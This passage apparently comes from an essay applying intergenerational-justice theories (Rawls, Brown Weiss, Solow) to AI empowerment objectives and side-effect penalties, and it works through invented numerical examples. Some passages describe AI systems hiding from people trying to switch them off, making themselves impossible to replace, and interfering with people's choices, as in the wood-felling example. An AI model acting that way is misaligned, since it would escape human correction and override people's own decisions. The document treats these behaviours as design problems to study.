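The obvious alternative is to forbid any decline in people's power at any time. This rule immediately blocks the irrigation scheme, but it also blocks much that we should welcome under the duty. The table compares the two rules on four invented plans, each starting from 8 goals. The percentages come from Heitzig and Potham's formula for the limit.

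| Plan | Goals people can reach | Allowance used when the AI chooses | Allowance used a year later | Passes a ban on any decline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | 8 for ever | 100% | 100% | Yes |
| Investment | 7 for 10 years, then 9 for ever | 91% | 80% | No |
| Temporary gain | 10 for 25 years, then 8 for ever | 96% | 120% | No |
| Irrigation | 16 for 125 years, then 4 for ever | 93% | 186% | No |

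The investment leaves people slightly worse off for ten years and everyone afterwards better off. Brundtland, Solow and Sen would surely accept it, and Heitzig and Potham's limit also allows it, but the ban on decline does not. The limit handles the temporary gain badly, although that gain leaves nobody worse off than today. It lets the AI begin, but a year later the AI has no permissible action because the gain has raised the level the limit requires.

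Two changes would remove most of these faults. A designer could fix the bar at the level people had when the AI started, 8 goals in this case, so that the temporary gain passes every year. The irrigation scheme would still pass for its first fifteen years and fail only when the fall was less than 110 years away and perhaps no longer preventable. So the designer could also require the AI to choose only actions after which it will always have another permissible one. Together, the changes rule out any certain and permanent fall below 8 goals, however late it comes and whatever the discount factor, because the test would fail no later than the year before the fall. But a fixed bar protects only the starting level, so if people reach 16 goals by their own efforts, the AI may later let them fall back to 8.

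Neither change deals with risk. The limit averages over possible outcomes, so it allows gambles. Suppose an action will permanently either double people's options from 8 to 16 or leave them with a single goal. The limit permits the action if the chance of ruin is at most 1 in 15. A year after a success, the AI may gamble again at slightly better odds, and over a long series of doublings the total chance of ruin can reach 1 in 8. A higher $\eta$ makes the AI more careful, and at $\eta=3$ the highest permissible risk in the first gamble falls to 1 in 585. Uncertainty about substitution also leads to gambles. If the AI halves the forest as before but quadruples the machines, the limit permits this as long as the AI thinks there is at most about a 23% chance that the two only work together. A rule that allowed no chance of decline would forbid every action, since every action carries some chance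 of it.

The limit also depends on how the AI counts people. If it counts whoever is alive at each moment, every birth lowers $P$ and so uses up some of the allowance. In a steadily growing society where nobody gains or loses options, no action would be permissible. Solow's duty concerns how well off people are individually, so a designer who followed him would have to measure power per person, which brings back the faults of averages.

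### Optimal, sustainable and safe

These rules differ most where a system can collapse suddenly. In climate science, a tipping point is a threshold beyond which a tiny push changes a system greatly. *Tipping points and cascading transitions* traces this definition to Lenton and colleagues. In *When optimization for governing human-environment tipping elements is neither sustainable nor safe*, Barfuss, Donges and colleagues (2018) compared three ways of managing such a system.

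The model has a prosperous state and a degraded one. In the prosperous state, a decision maker chooses each year between low pressure on the environment, which yields a guaranteed modest payoff, and high pressure, which usually yields more but may tip the system into the degraded state. The payoff in the degraded state is zero, and only low pressure gives a chance of recovery. A cautious policy always uses low pressure, while a risky one uses high pressure whenever the system is prosperous.

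Barfuss and colleagues call a policy optimal if no other has a higher discounted payoff. They call it sustainable if every state people end up visiting has a value above some acceptable minimum. This is their reading of Brundtland. They call it safe if people never leave the prosperous state in the long run, so the risky policy is never safe, however small the danger.

In units of the high payoff, the value of the risky policy in the prosperous state is

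$$v=\frac{(1-q)\,\big(1-(1-c)\gamma\big)}{1-(1-q-c)\gamma}$$

where $q$ is the yearly chance of collapse, $c$ the yearly chance of recovery and $\gamma$ the discount factor. The cautious policy is worth the low payoff, whatever the other numbers are. For the climate, Barfuss and colleagues assume that recovery is practically impossible. Take a discount factor of 0.97 and a low payoff half as large as the high one, the midpoints of the ranges they consider. If business as usual would cause a collapse after about 20 years on average, the risky policy is worth 0.38 and the cautious one 0.5, so caution is optimal, sustainable and safe. If the collapse takes about 50 years, the risky policy is worth 0.60 and becomes optimal, although it is certain to end in permanent collapse.

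They reach a similar verdict on farmland, using rough figures of a century for soils to degrade and three centuries for them to recover. The risky policy is probably optimal but neither sustainable nor safe, and it would leave the land degraded about three years in every four. They reach no verdict on fisheries because the answer depends too much on uncertain parameters.

All eight combinations of optimal, sustainable and safe occur somewhere in the model. When Barfuss and colleagues varied all five parameters evenly, the three criteria agreed in about 45% of cases. Where they disagreed, the most common result was an optimal policy that was neither sustainable nor safe. The criteria can still conflict without discounting. With a 5% yearly chance of collapse and a 20% chance of recovery, the risky policy is worth 0.76 at $\gamma=1$. It is then optimal, and sustainable for any minimum up to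 0.76, but not safe. The cautious policy is safe, but it leaves people too poor if the low payoff is below the acceptable minimum.

The model is deliberately crude. One decision maker stands for everybody, the payoff is a single number, and the timescales for climate, fish and soil are rough, illustrative estimates. Barfuss and colleagues also acknowledge that their definition of sustainability resembles weak sustainability. Because the definition is based on discounted value, a ruined lake can count as acceptable if people expect it to recover soon enough.

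They suggest a further criterion, that future decision makers have a large option space, which is close to what an empowerment objective measures. Heitzig and Potham's limit can stand in for this criterion in the 50-year climate case. If people can reach 8 goals under caution, 16 under high pressure, and one after the collapse, the payoff-optimal risky policy uses 350% of its allowance with $\eta=1$ and a discount factor of 0.97. If the collapse left people with 4 goals, the policy would still use 110%. The limit is stricter than ordinary optimization here because the measure penalizes years with few options far more than it rewards years with many.

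## Rawls's view that saving is owed until just institutions are secure

A poor society can meet the duty to leave undiminished capacity by staying poor, because each generation only has to hand on the little it received. The philosopher John Rawls asked more of poor societies and less of rich ones. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971, revised edition 1999), he argued that people must save until just institutions are secure, and after that only have to maintain them.

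### The just savings principle

Rawls derives principles of justice from a thought experiment called the original position, in which people choose the rules of their society from behind a veil of ignorance, without knowing their own wealth, talents or beliefs. He argues that they would put equal basic liberties first and fair opportunity next, and then adopt the *difference principle*, which allows inequalities only if they benefit the worst off.

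The parties also don't know which generation they belong to, or whether their society is rich or poor. They ask how much they would be willing to save at each stage of development if every other generation followed the same rule. Rawls has them imagine themselves as fathers, balancing what they would set aside for their sons and grandsons against what they would feel entitled to claim from their fathers and grandfathers.

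The parties in Rawls's original position arrive at a schedule of saving rates. Poor societies save little, because saving is hard for them, and richer ones save more. Once just institutions are firmly established and people can exercise all the basic liberties, net saving may fall to zero. Rawls thought nobody could yet define the rates precisely. He counted knowledge, culture and skills as capital, along with factories.

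The last stage need not be wealthy, and Rawls suspected that great wealth was more likely to be a hindrance. People may go on saving for other reasons, but justice doesn't require it. Like Ramsey, he rejected pure time preference, and he saw that utilitarianism without it could demand heavy sacrifices from poor generations for much richer ones. His savings principle avoids this because it has a stopping point.

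### Why the worst-off rule does not apply between generations

The first generation is usually the poorest, and later generations can send nothing back to it. If the difference principle applied across time, it would therefore forbid saving, or allow too little to make the basic liberties effective. Rawls instead makes the savings principle a constraint on the difference principle, so each generation does the best it can for its own worst off after saving what it owes to later generations.

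Rawls did not think it unjust that later people benefit from sacrifices they never repay. Time runs in one direction, and in his view only how institutions deal with that fact can be just or unjust. In *Are inequalities between us and the dead intergenerationally unjust?*, Gosseries (2019) argues that such inequalities can be unjust, whether the dead saved or used up resources, though this doesn't imply that anyone acted unjustly.

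### From family ties to a rule for every generation

Rawls assumes that the parties all belong to the same generation, though they don't know which one. Earlier generations have either saved or not, and nothing the parties decide can change that, so selfish parties would save nothing. In 1971 Rawls dealt with this by having the parties represent family lines and care about their descendants.

Barry criticized this assumption, and Jane English objected that Rawls had built the answer into his premises (Picchio 2024, *Rawls on Just Savings and Economic Growth*). Barry and others also saw a deeper weakness in basing justice on cooperation between people who take no interest in one another, since future people can do nothing for the living.

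The 1999 edition keeps the family ties and adds the condition that the parties must want all earlier generations to have followed the principle they choose. In his last works, Rawls dropped the ties and relied on this condition alone. He credited the idea to Thomas Nagel and Derek Parfit, and English had reached it independently.

An alternative is to include every generation in the original position. Barry took up this idea in 1989, according to Brandstedt's *The Savings Problem in the Original Position* (2016). Rawls had dismissed it because it would "stretch fantasy too far", and Brandstedt adds that the members would be negotiating over rules that decide whether they exist. In *Justice and Future Generations*, Hubin (1976) found Rawls's limit to people now alive somewhat arbitrary, since an assembly of all of them is also a fantasy, and suggested that a single chooser behind the veil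 would do. But a selfish chooser who knew that the past was fixed would still save nothing.

Mogensen, in *The good news about just saving*, asks what it means, in the revised condition, for the parties to "want" earlier generations to have followed a rule. If it means the rule they would most prefer, they would pick a very high saving rate, because they would receive the proceeds. The condition may also be as ad hoc as the family ties were. Mogensen proposes that the parties follow evidential decision theory, which recommends the act a person would most like to learn they will perform. If every generation reasons alike, a decision to save is evidence that earlier generations saved too, so selfish parties have a reason to save. Causal decision theory, which considers only an act's effects, gives them no such reason. Mogensen's proposal explains why the parties would save but does not set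 a rate.

### Whether the parties would stop saving

Picchio compares the rules with invented levels of income and wealth:

| Rule | First generation | Second | Third | Later generations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No saving | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Saving until institutions are secure | 1 | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| Saving without end | 1 | 3 | 4 | More than 5 |

Arrow pointed out in 1973 that parties who wanted to make the worst possible outcome as good as possible would choose not to save. Picchio thinks this caution is misplaced, because the first generation's burden is tolerable and the later gains are large. He instead has the parties choose the rule with the best possible outcome. They then prefer Rawls's rule to no saving, but prefer endless saving to both.

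The same reasoning would favour a rule that keeps every earlier generation at 1 so that the last one can be immensely rich. Picchio replies that the parties cannot picture themselves as the last generation, because nobody can know that they are. That reply would not work against a rule under which everyone saves for the hundredth generation. His appeal to reciprocity is stronger. If saving never ends, every generation after the first both receives and gives, whereas under Rawls's rule people in the final stage receive a great deal and give little. Rawls would answer that they owe their successors justice, and that greater wealth is a separate matter.

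Gaspart and Gosseries (2007), in *Are generational savings unjust?*, object from the other side. They justify early saving by the priority of equal liberty. Once liberties are secure, they apply the difference principle and conclude that saving is in principle as unfair as running capital down. Suppose that the worst-off people in every generation can reach 20 goals. One generation takes two units from its worst off and invests the money at the 2% yearly return of the growing-stock example. If all the proceeds go to the worst off in later generations, they can reach 21.3 goals. But the lowest level falls from 20 to 18, and the people who lose are poorer than the people who gain. An equal-weight AI with $\eta=1$ would accept this as soon as two later generations benefited.

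Gaspart and Gosseries allow exceptions, and they think growth can sometimes be compatible with putting the worst off first. An investment that repays the poor within their own lifetimes would seem to qualify. Attas (2009), in *A Transgenerational Difference Principle*, defends Rawls's arrangement on different grounds, treating the savings principle as a clause of the full difference principle. Picchio reports that Attas permits further saving if it benefits the least advantaged. Unless that condition covers the poor of the generation that saves, a majority could vote for investments that its own poor pay for.

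### An AI with a savings target

An empowerment objective built on Rawls's view would need a target stock, a schedule of saving rates and an instruction to stop requiring saving once the target is reached. In the growing-stock example, suppose people start with 100 units and can use 39% of the stock per generation without shrinking it. Suppose also that just institutions require a stock of 200. The AI asks people to save 10% of their income until the stock reaches 120, 15% until it reaches 150 and 20% until it reaches 200. These rates are invented. The last column applies Heitzig and Potham's formula with equal weights and $\eta=1$.

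| Generation | Stock it inherits under the schedule | Share of income it saves | Goals it can reach under the schedule | Goals it can reach under equal weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 10% | 35 | 22 |
| 4 | 120 | 15% | 40 | 46 |
| 7 | 159 | 20% | 50 | 97 |
| 9 | 202 | 0% | 79 | 159 |
| 21 | 202 | 0% | 79 | 3,100 |

The first generation gives up 0.15 bits compared with living on its income, whereas under equal weight it saves 44% and gives up 0.83 bits. This leniency leaves later people worse off, and after 500 years they can reach about one fortieth as many goals as they could have.

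The target protects the first generation much less than the schedule does. Suppose that the AI has no schedule and tries only to make the total shortfall from the target as small as possible:

$$\sum_i \max\left(0,\;\frac{1}{x_i}-\frac{1}{x^*}\right)$$

Here $x_i$ is the number of goals that generation $i$ can reach, and $x^*$ is 78, the number a stock of 200 can support forever. Generations at or above the target add nothing to the sum. The first generation would then save 34% of its income, or 42% if the target were 1,000 units. A designer who sets a high target to be safe would therefore impose most of the sacrifice that weighting all generations equally would require, unless the burden at each stage is separately limited.

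Like Ramsey's total of shortfalls from Bliss, this sum can stay finite without a discount, because it stops growing once people reach the target and remain there. Gains above the target don't change the sum, but on Rawls's view nobody owes those gains.

Once people have reached the target, every plan that keeps them there scores the same, so the designer has to decide what the AI does next. It could help people with whatever they choose, as long as they stay at or above the target. That rule might permit a lot of waste. Picchio reads Rawls as requiring a sufficient level that people must reach and then maintain. On that reading, a generation that inherits 400 units when 200 are enough could use 278 and still leave its successors 200. Those successors could reach 78 goals each, instead of the 156 that the larger stock would have supported.

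Gosseries sorts theories by whether they forbid, allow or require a generation to save or to run capital down. Theories that require only a sufficient level allow both above that level, while the rule he and Gaspart defend forbids both, with exceptions. For an AI, their rule protects better against waste, but it also keeps people at whatever level they happen to have reached.

### What the AI would have to measure

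Rawls defines the savings principle from the standpoint of the least advantaged in each generation, so the target has to apply to the person with the least power, not to aggregate power $P$. With $\xi=1$, ten people who can each reach 8 goals have the same aggregate power as nine who can each reach 36 and one who can reach only 1, so a target for $P$ would treat both societies as equally just.

To follow Rawls, the AI would also have to check liberties one by one, with a minimum for each. Rawls ranks the basic liberties above any gain in income, but in Heitzig and Potham's measure, one more thing to buy can make up for losing the vote. Adding "vote the government out" to the list of goals wouldn't change this, because gaining another goal could still make up for losing that one.

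Security is harder to measure. Suppose people in one town can reach eight goals because courts protect them, and people in another can reach the same eight because their ruler permits it. If the AI's model predicts that the ruler may change his mind, the second town scores lower on long-term power. If it predicts that he won't, the towns score the same, although only people in the first hold their liberties as a right.

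A count of people's options at one moment isn't enough even to predict whether their institutions will last. Schmidt and Barrett list low corruption, sound decision-making and conditions for collective action among the things that make institutions good. They also cite work by Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson on two kinds of cycle. In one, inclusive economies and inclusive politics strengthen each other. In the other, groups that extract wealth capture the government and use it to extract more. Two countries with the same number of reachable goals today could be in opposite cycles.

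To answer the savings problem, Brandstedt proposes adding "sustainability of values" to the basic goods that the parties want more of, because many of people's current values and projects depend on others continuing them. If no children are learning a language, its last two elderly speakers can have nearly as many conversations this year as they would otherwise, but they have far less of what they care about.

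### Who decides when the target is met

Rawls's parties are imaginary, so real people have to decide when the target has been met. He leaves the details to circumstances and describes saving as a political judgment, since the least advantaged save mostly by supporting policies that will benefit their successors. Brandstedt stresses that in Rawls's later method citizens, not theorists, have the final say on what counts as fair. By the same reasoning, an AI's designers could propose a target but not settle it alone.

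But citizens have an interest in declaring the target met, because doing so ends their own saving. An AI would not share that interest, but its judgment would depend on its forecast of how long institutions last. Stopping too early is also a larger mistake than stopping too late. If the AI in the example stops one generation too late, that generation gives up 0.32 bits it did not owe. If it stops when the stock is 159, everybody afterwards has 0.35 bits less, and their institutions rest on too small a base, until somebody reopens the question. This favours stopping late and reviewing the target regularly, but Gaspart and Gosseries would point out that the poorest people in the generation that saves too long may bear the loss.

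## The view that choices should be kept open and reversible

A generation can meet Rawls's target, or leave capacity undiminished, and still permanently remove some choices. For example, it might drain the last marshes and spend the proceeds on universities. Later generations could then do more things, but they could never see a marsh. The view that choices should stay open holds that the living owe later people a range of choices, and that letting them do more overall doesn't justify removing a whole kind of choice.

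### Conserving options

The American legal scholar Edith Brown Weiss developed this view in her 1989 book *In Fairness to Future Generations* and restated it in a 1992 chapter for the United Nations University. She sees each generation as a trustee of the Earth for later ones, with a right to use what it inherits. Each generation must leave the planet in no worse condition than it found it and give people fair access to it. It must also conserve the diversity of natural and cultural resources, a principle she calls "conservation of options". Like Solow, she doesn't ask the living to predict what later people will want.

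She gives the example of a trust that holds shares in two energy companies and a computer company. If the trustee swaps them for weaker companies of the same kinds, the trust loses value but stays as diverse as before. If the trustee puts everything into one oil company, the value may not change, but the trust loses its diversity. An empowerment objective measures something closer to value than to diversity, because it counts reachable goals without regard to their kind.

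Brown Weiss argues that conserving options doesn't require freezing everything, which would leave poor people poor. New technology can conserve options too, since solar panels take up farmland but spare scarce fuels. She requires only that diversity be maintained "on balance", so she lets some choices close in exchange for others. She is stricter about unique things that a dam or a mine would destroy, because future people might have paid a lot to keep them. Some conflicts remain. The National Academies' *Sustaining Our Water Resources* (1993) describes poor communities that get their drinking water by pumping it out of the ground faster than nature replaces it.

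Brown Weiss would judge whether an act violates later people's rights by asking how far its effects reach, whether anyone could reverse them at an acceptable cost, and whether many people would find them significant. Her examples include waste that nobody can reliably contain and the destruction of libraries and gene banks. She also warns against turning concern for future generations into "a blunt instrument to thwart proposals for change".

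Political choices matter as well as natural resources. The article on freedom of choice in UNESCO's *Declaration on the Responsibilities of the Present Generations Towards Future Generations* (1997) states that it is important to make every effort to let present and future generations choose their own political, economic and social systems. An AI could look after the world's forests and gene banks and still violate that article by making itself impossible to replace. The United Nations' *Declaration on Future Generations* (2024) defines future generations as those that do not yet exist. Neither declaration is legally binding.

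### Leaving the long run undecided

Some philosophers apply the same reasoning to the whole future of humanity. In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, Bostrom (2013) argues that if people are deeply uncertain about their ultimate aims, they should preserve and improve their ability to recognize what is valuable and steer towards it. He sees this as a reason to prevent human extinction and other permanent disasters.

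Critics reply that the value of an option depends on the people who will later hold it. *The option value argument doesn't work when it's most needed* collects several versions of this objection. If humanity's descendants are indifferent or malicious, they will use their options badly, and keeping those options open will not have helped. The objection has less force against an empowerment objective, which counts people's control whatever they do with it. But ignoring how people use their control causes trouble when an option is dangerous.

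The philosopher William MacAskill proposes practical ways to keep options open in Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025). He thinks artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI about as capable as people across the board, could force civilization onto one path, and he wants to delay the decisions that would do so. He would prevent anyone from using AGI to set up an autocracy. He would also postpone large claims on resources in space. The sun produces about a billion times as much energy as reaches the Earth, so a country that captured much of it could outgrow all the others without a war. The restriction could start once the space economy reaches, say, 1% of the Earth's. He would also slow the "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves AI.

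MacAskill's simplest proposal is that major new laws and institutions should expire unless people renew them, perhaps after 20 years. Thomas Jefferson thought that every constitution naturally lapses after 19 years, because the Earth belongs to the living. MacAskill's example of a successful temporary arrangement is Intelsat, which built the first global network of communications satellites. Its members began with interim agreements, started to negotiate permanent ones after five years and brought those into force four years later. The temporary terms made it easier for countries other than the United States to join.

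The discount factor and the list of people in an empowerment objective could expire in the same way. Expiry dates would go against the AI's tendency, since Heitzig and Potham expect their AI to make binding commitments where it can. A designer could allow commitments that help people plan, but only for a fixed term.

MacAskill admits that many of his ideas may prove misguided or even harmful. For example, slowing the intelligence explosion is easiest for a country far ahead of its rivals, but such a lead also makes it easier for one group to take control of everything. A delay meant to keep choices open could therefore leave people with fewer of them.

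### How long a nuclear repository should stay reversible

France has had to decide how many years this duty lasts. Its most dangerous nuclear waste makes up about 3% of the volume of its radioactive waste but over 99% of the radioactivity, according to a minister's answer to the National Assembly. The government plans to bury this waste deep underground at Cigéo, a site in the north-east of the country.

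The Conseil constitutionnel's *Décision n° 2023-1066 QPC* (2023), a ruling by France's constitutional court, quotes the law that applies to the project, which defines reversibility as the ability of successive generations either to continue building and operating a repository in stages, or to reassess earlier choices and change how they manage the waste. The operator must build gradually, be able to remove packages of waste, and test this during a pilot phase. Officials must review reversibility at least every five years. The licence sets how long the repository must stay reversible, which must be at least 100 years, and only a new act of parliament can authorize final closure.

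The government distinguished a reversible repository from temporary storage in the Assemblée nationale's *Sous-amendement n° 231*, an amendment to an earlier waste law. Somebody has to remove stored waste after a fixed period, whereas later generations can leave waste in a repository.

Environmental groups challenged the law because it doesn't guarantee reversibility beyond 100 years, even though the waste could do irreparable damage to water supplies later. The court agreed that when lawmakers adopt measures that could cause serious and lasting environmental harm, they must preserve future generations' freedom to choose how to meet their needs. But it upheld the law, because parliament had aimed to protect people and the environment from the long-term spread of radioactive material and to avoid leaving the whole burden to future generations.

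The best argument for closing the repository is the burden of keeping it reversible. A reversible repository gives every generation a choice about the waste, but somebody has to pay for it, maintain it and guard it. If war or neglect had a one-in-a-thousand chance of ending this work each year (an invented figure), the chance of it ending would be about 10% within a century and 63% within a thousand years. A well-sealed repository would still protect people who had forgotten it existed.

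The opposing argument is that people may learn how to deal with the waste. Pierre-Franck Chevet, who headed the nuclear safety authority, told a parliamentary inquiry into nuclear safety that a new technology might well exist in a century or so. The inquiry's *Rapport de la Commission d'enquête* describes the project as a commitment for 10,000 generations. At 25 years each, the minimum of 100 years covers four of them. In a contribution to a public debate on waste, the Université de Pau et des Pays de l'Adour (2026) called the legal definition imprecise and quoted an opponent of Cigéo who thinks reversibility merely makes it easier to push decisions through. Global Chance (2024), a French energy policy association, observed that the court had taken the project's reversibility for granted. The association also checked how the licence application dealt with it.

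Under Heitzig and Potham's measure, whether an AI should keep the repository reversible would depend largely on how the designer words the goals. Suppose that a generation can reach 100 goals that have nothing to do with the waste. If the designer lists "waste removed" and "waste left in place" as two further goals, keeping the repository reversible adds one reachable goal, and the AI would give up at most 1% of the others for it. But a designer could instead combine every other goal with each fate of the waste, such as "become a doctor and have the waste removed". A reversible repository would then double the number of reachable goals, and the AI would give up as many as half of the others for it. One of Heitzig and Potham's axioms favours this second list, because it requires power over unrelated parts of life to add up in bits. On that list, any yes-or-no choice is worth a whole bit, even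 if nobody cares about it.

### How an AI can measure the options it closes

AI researchers took up reversibility as a way to stop robots from causing unintended damage. A designer who rewards a robot for carrying a box across a room may forget to mention the vase in its way. One remedy is to also reward the robot for being able to return everything to its starting state. This fails when the task itself can't be undone. A robot that makes an omelette loses that whole reward when it breaks the first egg, so the reward no longer discourages further damage, such as setting the kitchen on fire.

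Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, instead penalize an AI for each possible state of the world that it makes harder to reach:

$$d(s;s')=\frac{1}{|\mathcal{S}|}\sum_{y\in\mathcal{S}}\max\big(R(s';y)-R(s;y),\;0\big)$$

Here $s$ is the current state and $s'$ is a baseline, such as the state the world would be in if the AI had done nothing. $R(x;y)$ is how easily the AI could get from state $x$ to state $y$. It is 1 if the AI is already there, lower if getting there takes longer, and 0 if getting there is impossible. The sum runs over all states $\mathcal{S}$. In a grid where a box blocked the way, a robot penalized only for being unable to return to its starting state pushed the box into a corner, where it stayed stuck. Under relative reachability, the robot took a slightly longer route and pushed the box aside to where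 it could still be moved.

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, developed attainable utility preservation. It compares how well the AI could pursue a set of other goals after an action with how well it could pursue them after doing nothing:

$$\text{Penalty}(s,a)=\sum_{i}\big|Q_i(s,a)-Q_i(s,\varnothing)\big|$$

Here $Q_i(s,a)$ is how well the AI could do at goal $i$ if it took action $a$ in state $s$, and $\varnothing$ means doing nothing. The penalty applies to gains as well as losses. A penalty for losses alone would not discourage the AI from hiding from people who were about to switch it off, because hiding would make it better at reaching every goal. The goals can be random, and five were enough to make the AI careful in the tests.

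These measures are closer than empowerment is to Brown Weiss's view. Suppose 8 of 14 possible outcomes are within reach, and a plan would permanently rule out 2 of those 8 but open up the other 6. Empowerment would rise from 3 bits to 3.6, because people could then reach 12 outcomes. Relative reachability ignores the gains and gives a penalty of 2/14, or 0.14. If gains count too, as in Turner and colleagues' method, the penalty is 8/14, or 0.57. As Krakovna and colleagues point out, an AI that took sushi off a conveyor belt and put a vase in its place might leave empowerment unchanged.

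However, both penalties track the AI's own abilities, a criticism Heitzig and Potham make. An AI could lock the world's last seeds in a vault that only it can open and count no options as lost. To protect future people, a designer would have to calculate what those people, rather than the AI, could reach.

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, give a simpler reason to avoid side effects, which is that people may want the AI to do something else in the same place later. In their method, the AI earns an extra reward for how well it could carry out an unknown future task from the state it leaves behind. A robot in *Anticipatory Planning* (2023) was similarly taught to consider the effort later jobs would take, and it put a block where the block wouldn't need to be moved again.

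*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) adjusted the strength of Turner and colleagues' penalty statistically to limit how often bad outcomes occur in the long run. This is useful when people can repair the mistakes, but a low failure rate offers little reassurance if a single failure is permanent.

### When the AI stops other people

An AI that values open options has a reason to stop other people from removing them. Suppose Ines is about to fell an old wood she owns. Two future tasks are equally likely, one that requires the wood standing and one that requires it felled. If the wood stands, the AI can do the first task at once, for a score of 1, and the second after one step, for a score of 0.99 with a discount factor of 0.99 per step. The average is 0.995. If Ines fells the wood, the scores are 0 and 1 and the average is 0.5, so the AI has an incentive to stop her. By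 Krakovna and colleagues' formula, it would let her go ahead only if the task that requires the wood felled were at least 100 times as likely as the other.

They call this interference, and to prevent it they compare the AI's situation with what would have happened under a baseline policy, such as doing nothing. If the AI does nothing, Ines fells the wood and any task that needs it standing becomes impossible, so the AI gets no credit for being able to do such a task. With this change, stopping Ines scores 0.495 and letting her go ahead scores 0.5, so the AI has no reason to stop her.

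They tested this in small grid worlds. In one, a conveyor belt carried sushi to a hungry customer, and the AI could take it off the belt. In the others, the AI could get boxes stuck where nobody could move them. The table shows the average number of unwanted acts per run:

| Extra reward | Taking the customer's sushi | Pushing a box into a corner | Getting boxes stuck while collecting two coins |
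|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Being able to return to the start | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Future tasks | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Future tasks with a baseline | 0 | 0 | 0 |

These figures come from exact calculations, which are possible only in tiny worlds. In a larger puzzle with three coins, the researchers had to estimate the extra reward with a neural network, and the AI still caused about one side effect per run, compared with three without it.

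The choice of baseline is difficult. If the baseline is the *starting state*, every change counts as damage, even the movement of a clock's hands, so the AI interferes to prevent changes it didn't cause. If the baseline is *never having acted*, the AI may undo its own good work. A robot rewarded for rescuing a vase from a conveyor belt can collect its reward and then put the vase back, because the vase would have broken without it. If the baseline is *doing nothing at the latest step*, the AI has no reason to undo its work, but it may neglect problems it has already caused. When opening a door will let the wind knock over a vase, the AI is penalized as it opens the door and gains nothing by closing it afterwards. Krakovna and colleagues recommended this last baseline in 2018, but by 2020 they preferred the comparison with never having acted because of such delayed effects.

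Delayed effects are what matter for future people. Under the step-by-step baseline, an AI that helped build a dam would have no incentive to repair it a century later. But comparing against a world without the AI is also difficult, because nobody can say what that world would be like after 100 years. Krakovna and colleagues' proof that their method prevents interference covers only environments where nothing happens by chance. If a visitor knocks over a vase one time in ten, the AI should let that happen in those cases without breaking the vase in the other nine, and they don't know how to achieve this outside a simulation.

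The default of doing nothing can also be disastrous. If an AI driving a car on a winding road does nothing, the car crashes, so an AI judged against that default isn't penalized for spilling the passenger's coffee. If an AI runs a city's water supply, almost anything it does will leave more options open than doing nothing would.

If an AI's effects are measured against a baseline, its duty to keep options open becomes a duty not to close them itself. It would let Ines cut down her wood and let her neighbours drain an aquifer, however much people lost later. This suits a household robot, but it doesn't give future people the protection Brown Weiss wanted.

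An empowerment objective has no such baseline, and Krakovna and colleagues warned in 2018 that maximizing empowerment would encourage interference. Suppose there are ten generations of one person each, beginning with Ines. The standing wood lets each generation reach four goals, and felling the wood is a fifth goal. Without the wood, later generations can reach only two. The AI treats Ines's five goals as equally likely, so it puts the chance that she fells the wood at 20%. In Heitzig and Potham's sum, a lower value means more power. With no discount and $\xi=\eta=\rho=1$, the sum is 2.45 if the AI stops everyone but the last generation from felling the wood. If it also leaves Ines free to choose, the expected sum is 2.86. It would stop her even if only one generation came after her. An AI that counted only Ines would let her choose, because a fifth goal lowers the sum.

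Heitzig and Potham's limit for an AI with other work to do has the same effect. It resembles a starting-state baseline because it compares the long run with the present. The AI could break the limit by letting somebody else cause a decline, just as it could by causing one itself, so it might have to step in.

### Options that may not deserve keeping

Some options are dangerous to other people. An AI that gives every reachable state the same weight would count a city in ruins as one more option worth keeping. *Nick Bostrom an introduction* summarizes Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis as the claim that innovation by trial and error creates increasingly catastrophic risks as technology grows more powerful. If that is right, keeping every technology open to everyone could eventually destroy everyone's options.

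Krakovna and colleagues suggested in 2018 that an AI could learn from people's feedback how much weight to give different states. But that feedback would come from living people, who would then be deciding which options are worth preserving for people in 2200. MacAskill chooses between options on a different basis. He wants to prevent anyone from using AI to seize power because that would take away everyone else's choices.

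Heitzig and Potham's measure does something similar without a special rule. Suppose that ten people can reach 8 goals each. One of them could acquire a weapon that would let her reach 16, but if she used it, the other nine could reach only 1 each. With $\xi=\eta=\rho=1$, the AI allows the weapon only if the chance that she uses it is below 1 in 126. Even if the weapon gave her unlimited power, the threshold would rise only to 1 in 63, because the measure gives less weight to gains by people who already have many options. If using the original weapon would also leave the next nine generations with one goal per person, and the AI counts them, the threshold falls to about 1 in 1,400. Counting future people therefore makes the AI stricter about dangerous options, though its decision still depends on how well it can estimate the chance of use.

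Permanently closing off an option, such as building nuclear weapons, may also mean destroying knowledge. Brown Weiss counts the destruction of essential knowledge, such as how long nuclear waste takes to decay, as a wrong to later generations. The physics that people need to understand buried waste overlaps with the physics they would need to build a bomb. An AI could instead restrict access to weapons-grade material, a restriction that later people could reverse if they had good reason.

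## When avoiding an irreversible step is worth its cost

A restriction that later people could lift still burdens the people who live under it. Anyone who wants to keep choices open therefore has to decide how much the living should give up to avoid an irreversible step, meaning an act after which nobody can restore some earlier situation without an unacceptable sacrifice. Economists worked out part of the answer in the 1970s. Quasi-option value, sometimes just called option value, is the gain from being able to use later information, which people get only if they put off the irreversible step.

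Fisher and Krutilla (1983), in *The Economic Theory of Nature Preservation*, argue that what matters is whether people can repair a decision's effects, since every decision is irreversible in the trivial sense that nobody can go back to the moment before it. A manufacturer who produces too much can produce less next month. One who builds too large a factory has wasted the money, but this has little effect on the rest of the economy. Using the hot water under Yellowstone National Park to generate electricity would eventually stop the geysers, and nobody could restart them. Preserving the geysers would leave the option to drill later.

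### What waiting is worth

The idea of quasi-option value comes from work by the French economist Claude Henry and from Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher's *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, both from 1974. A small example with invented numbers shows how it works.

Suppose clearing a site yields 3 now and 8 later. If people leave it intact, it has an equal chance of being worth 20 or 0 to the next generation, which can still clear it and gain 8. Clearing it now gives 11. Preserving it for good gives 10 on average, so a planner who compares only these two plans will clear it. But suppose research will reveal what the site is worth before the next generation has to decide. That generation will keep the site if it is worth 20 and clear it if it is worth nothing, which gives 14 on average. The quasi-option value is 14 minus 10, or 4.

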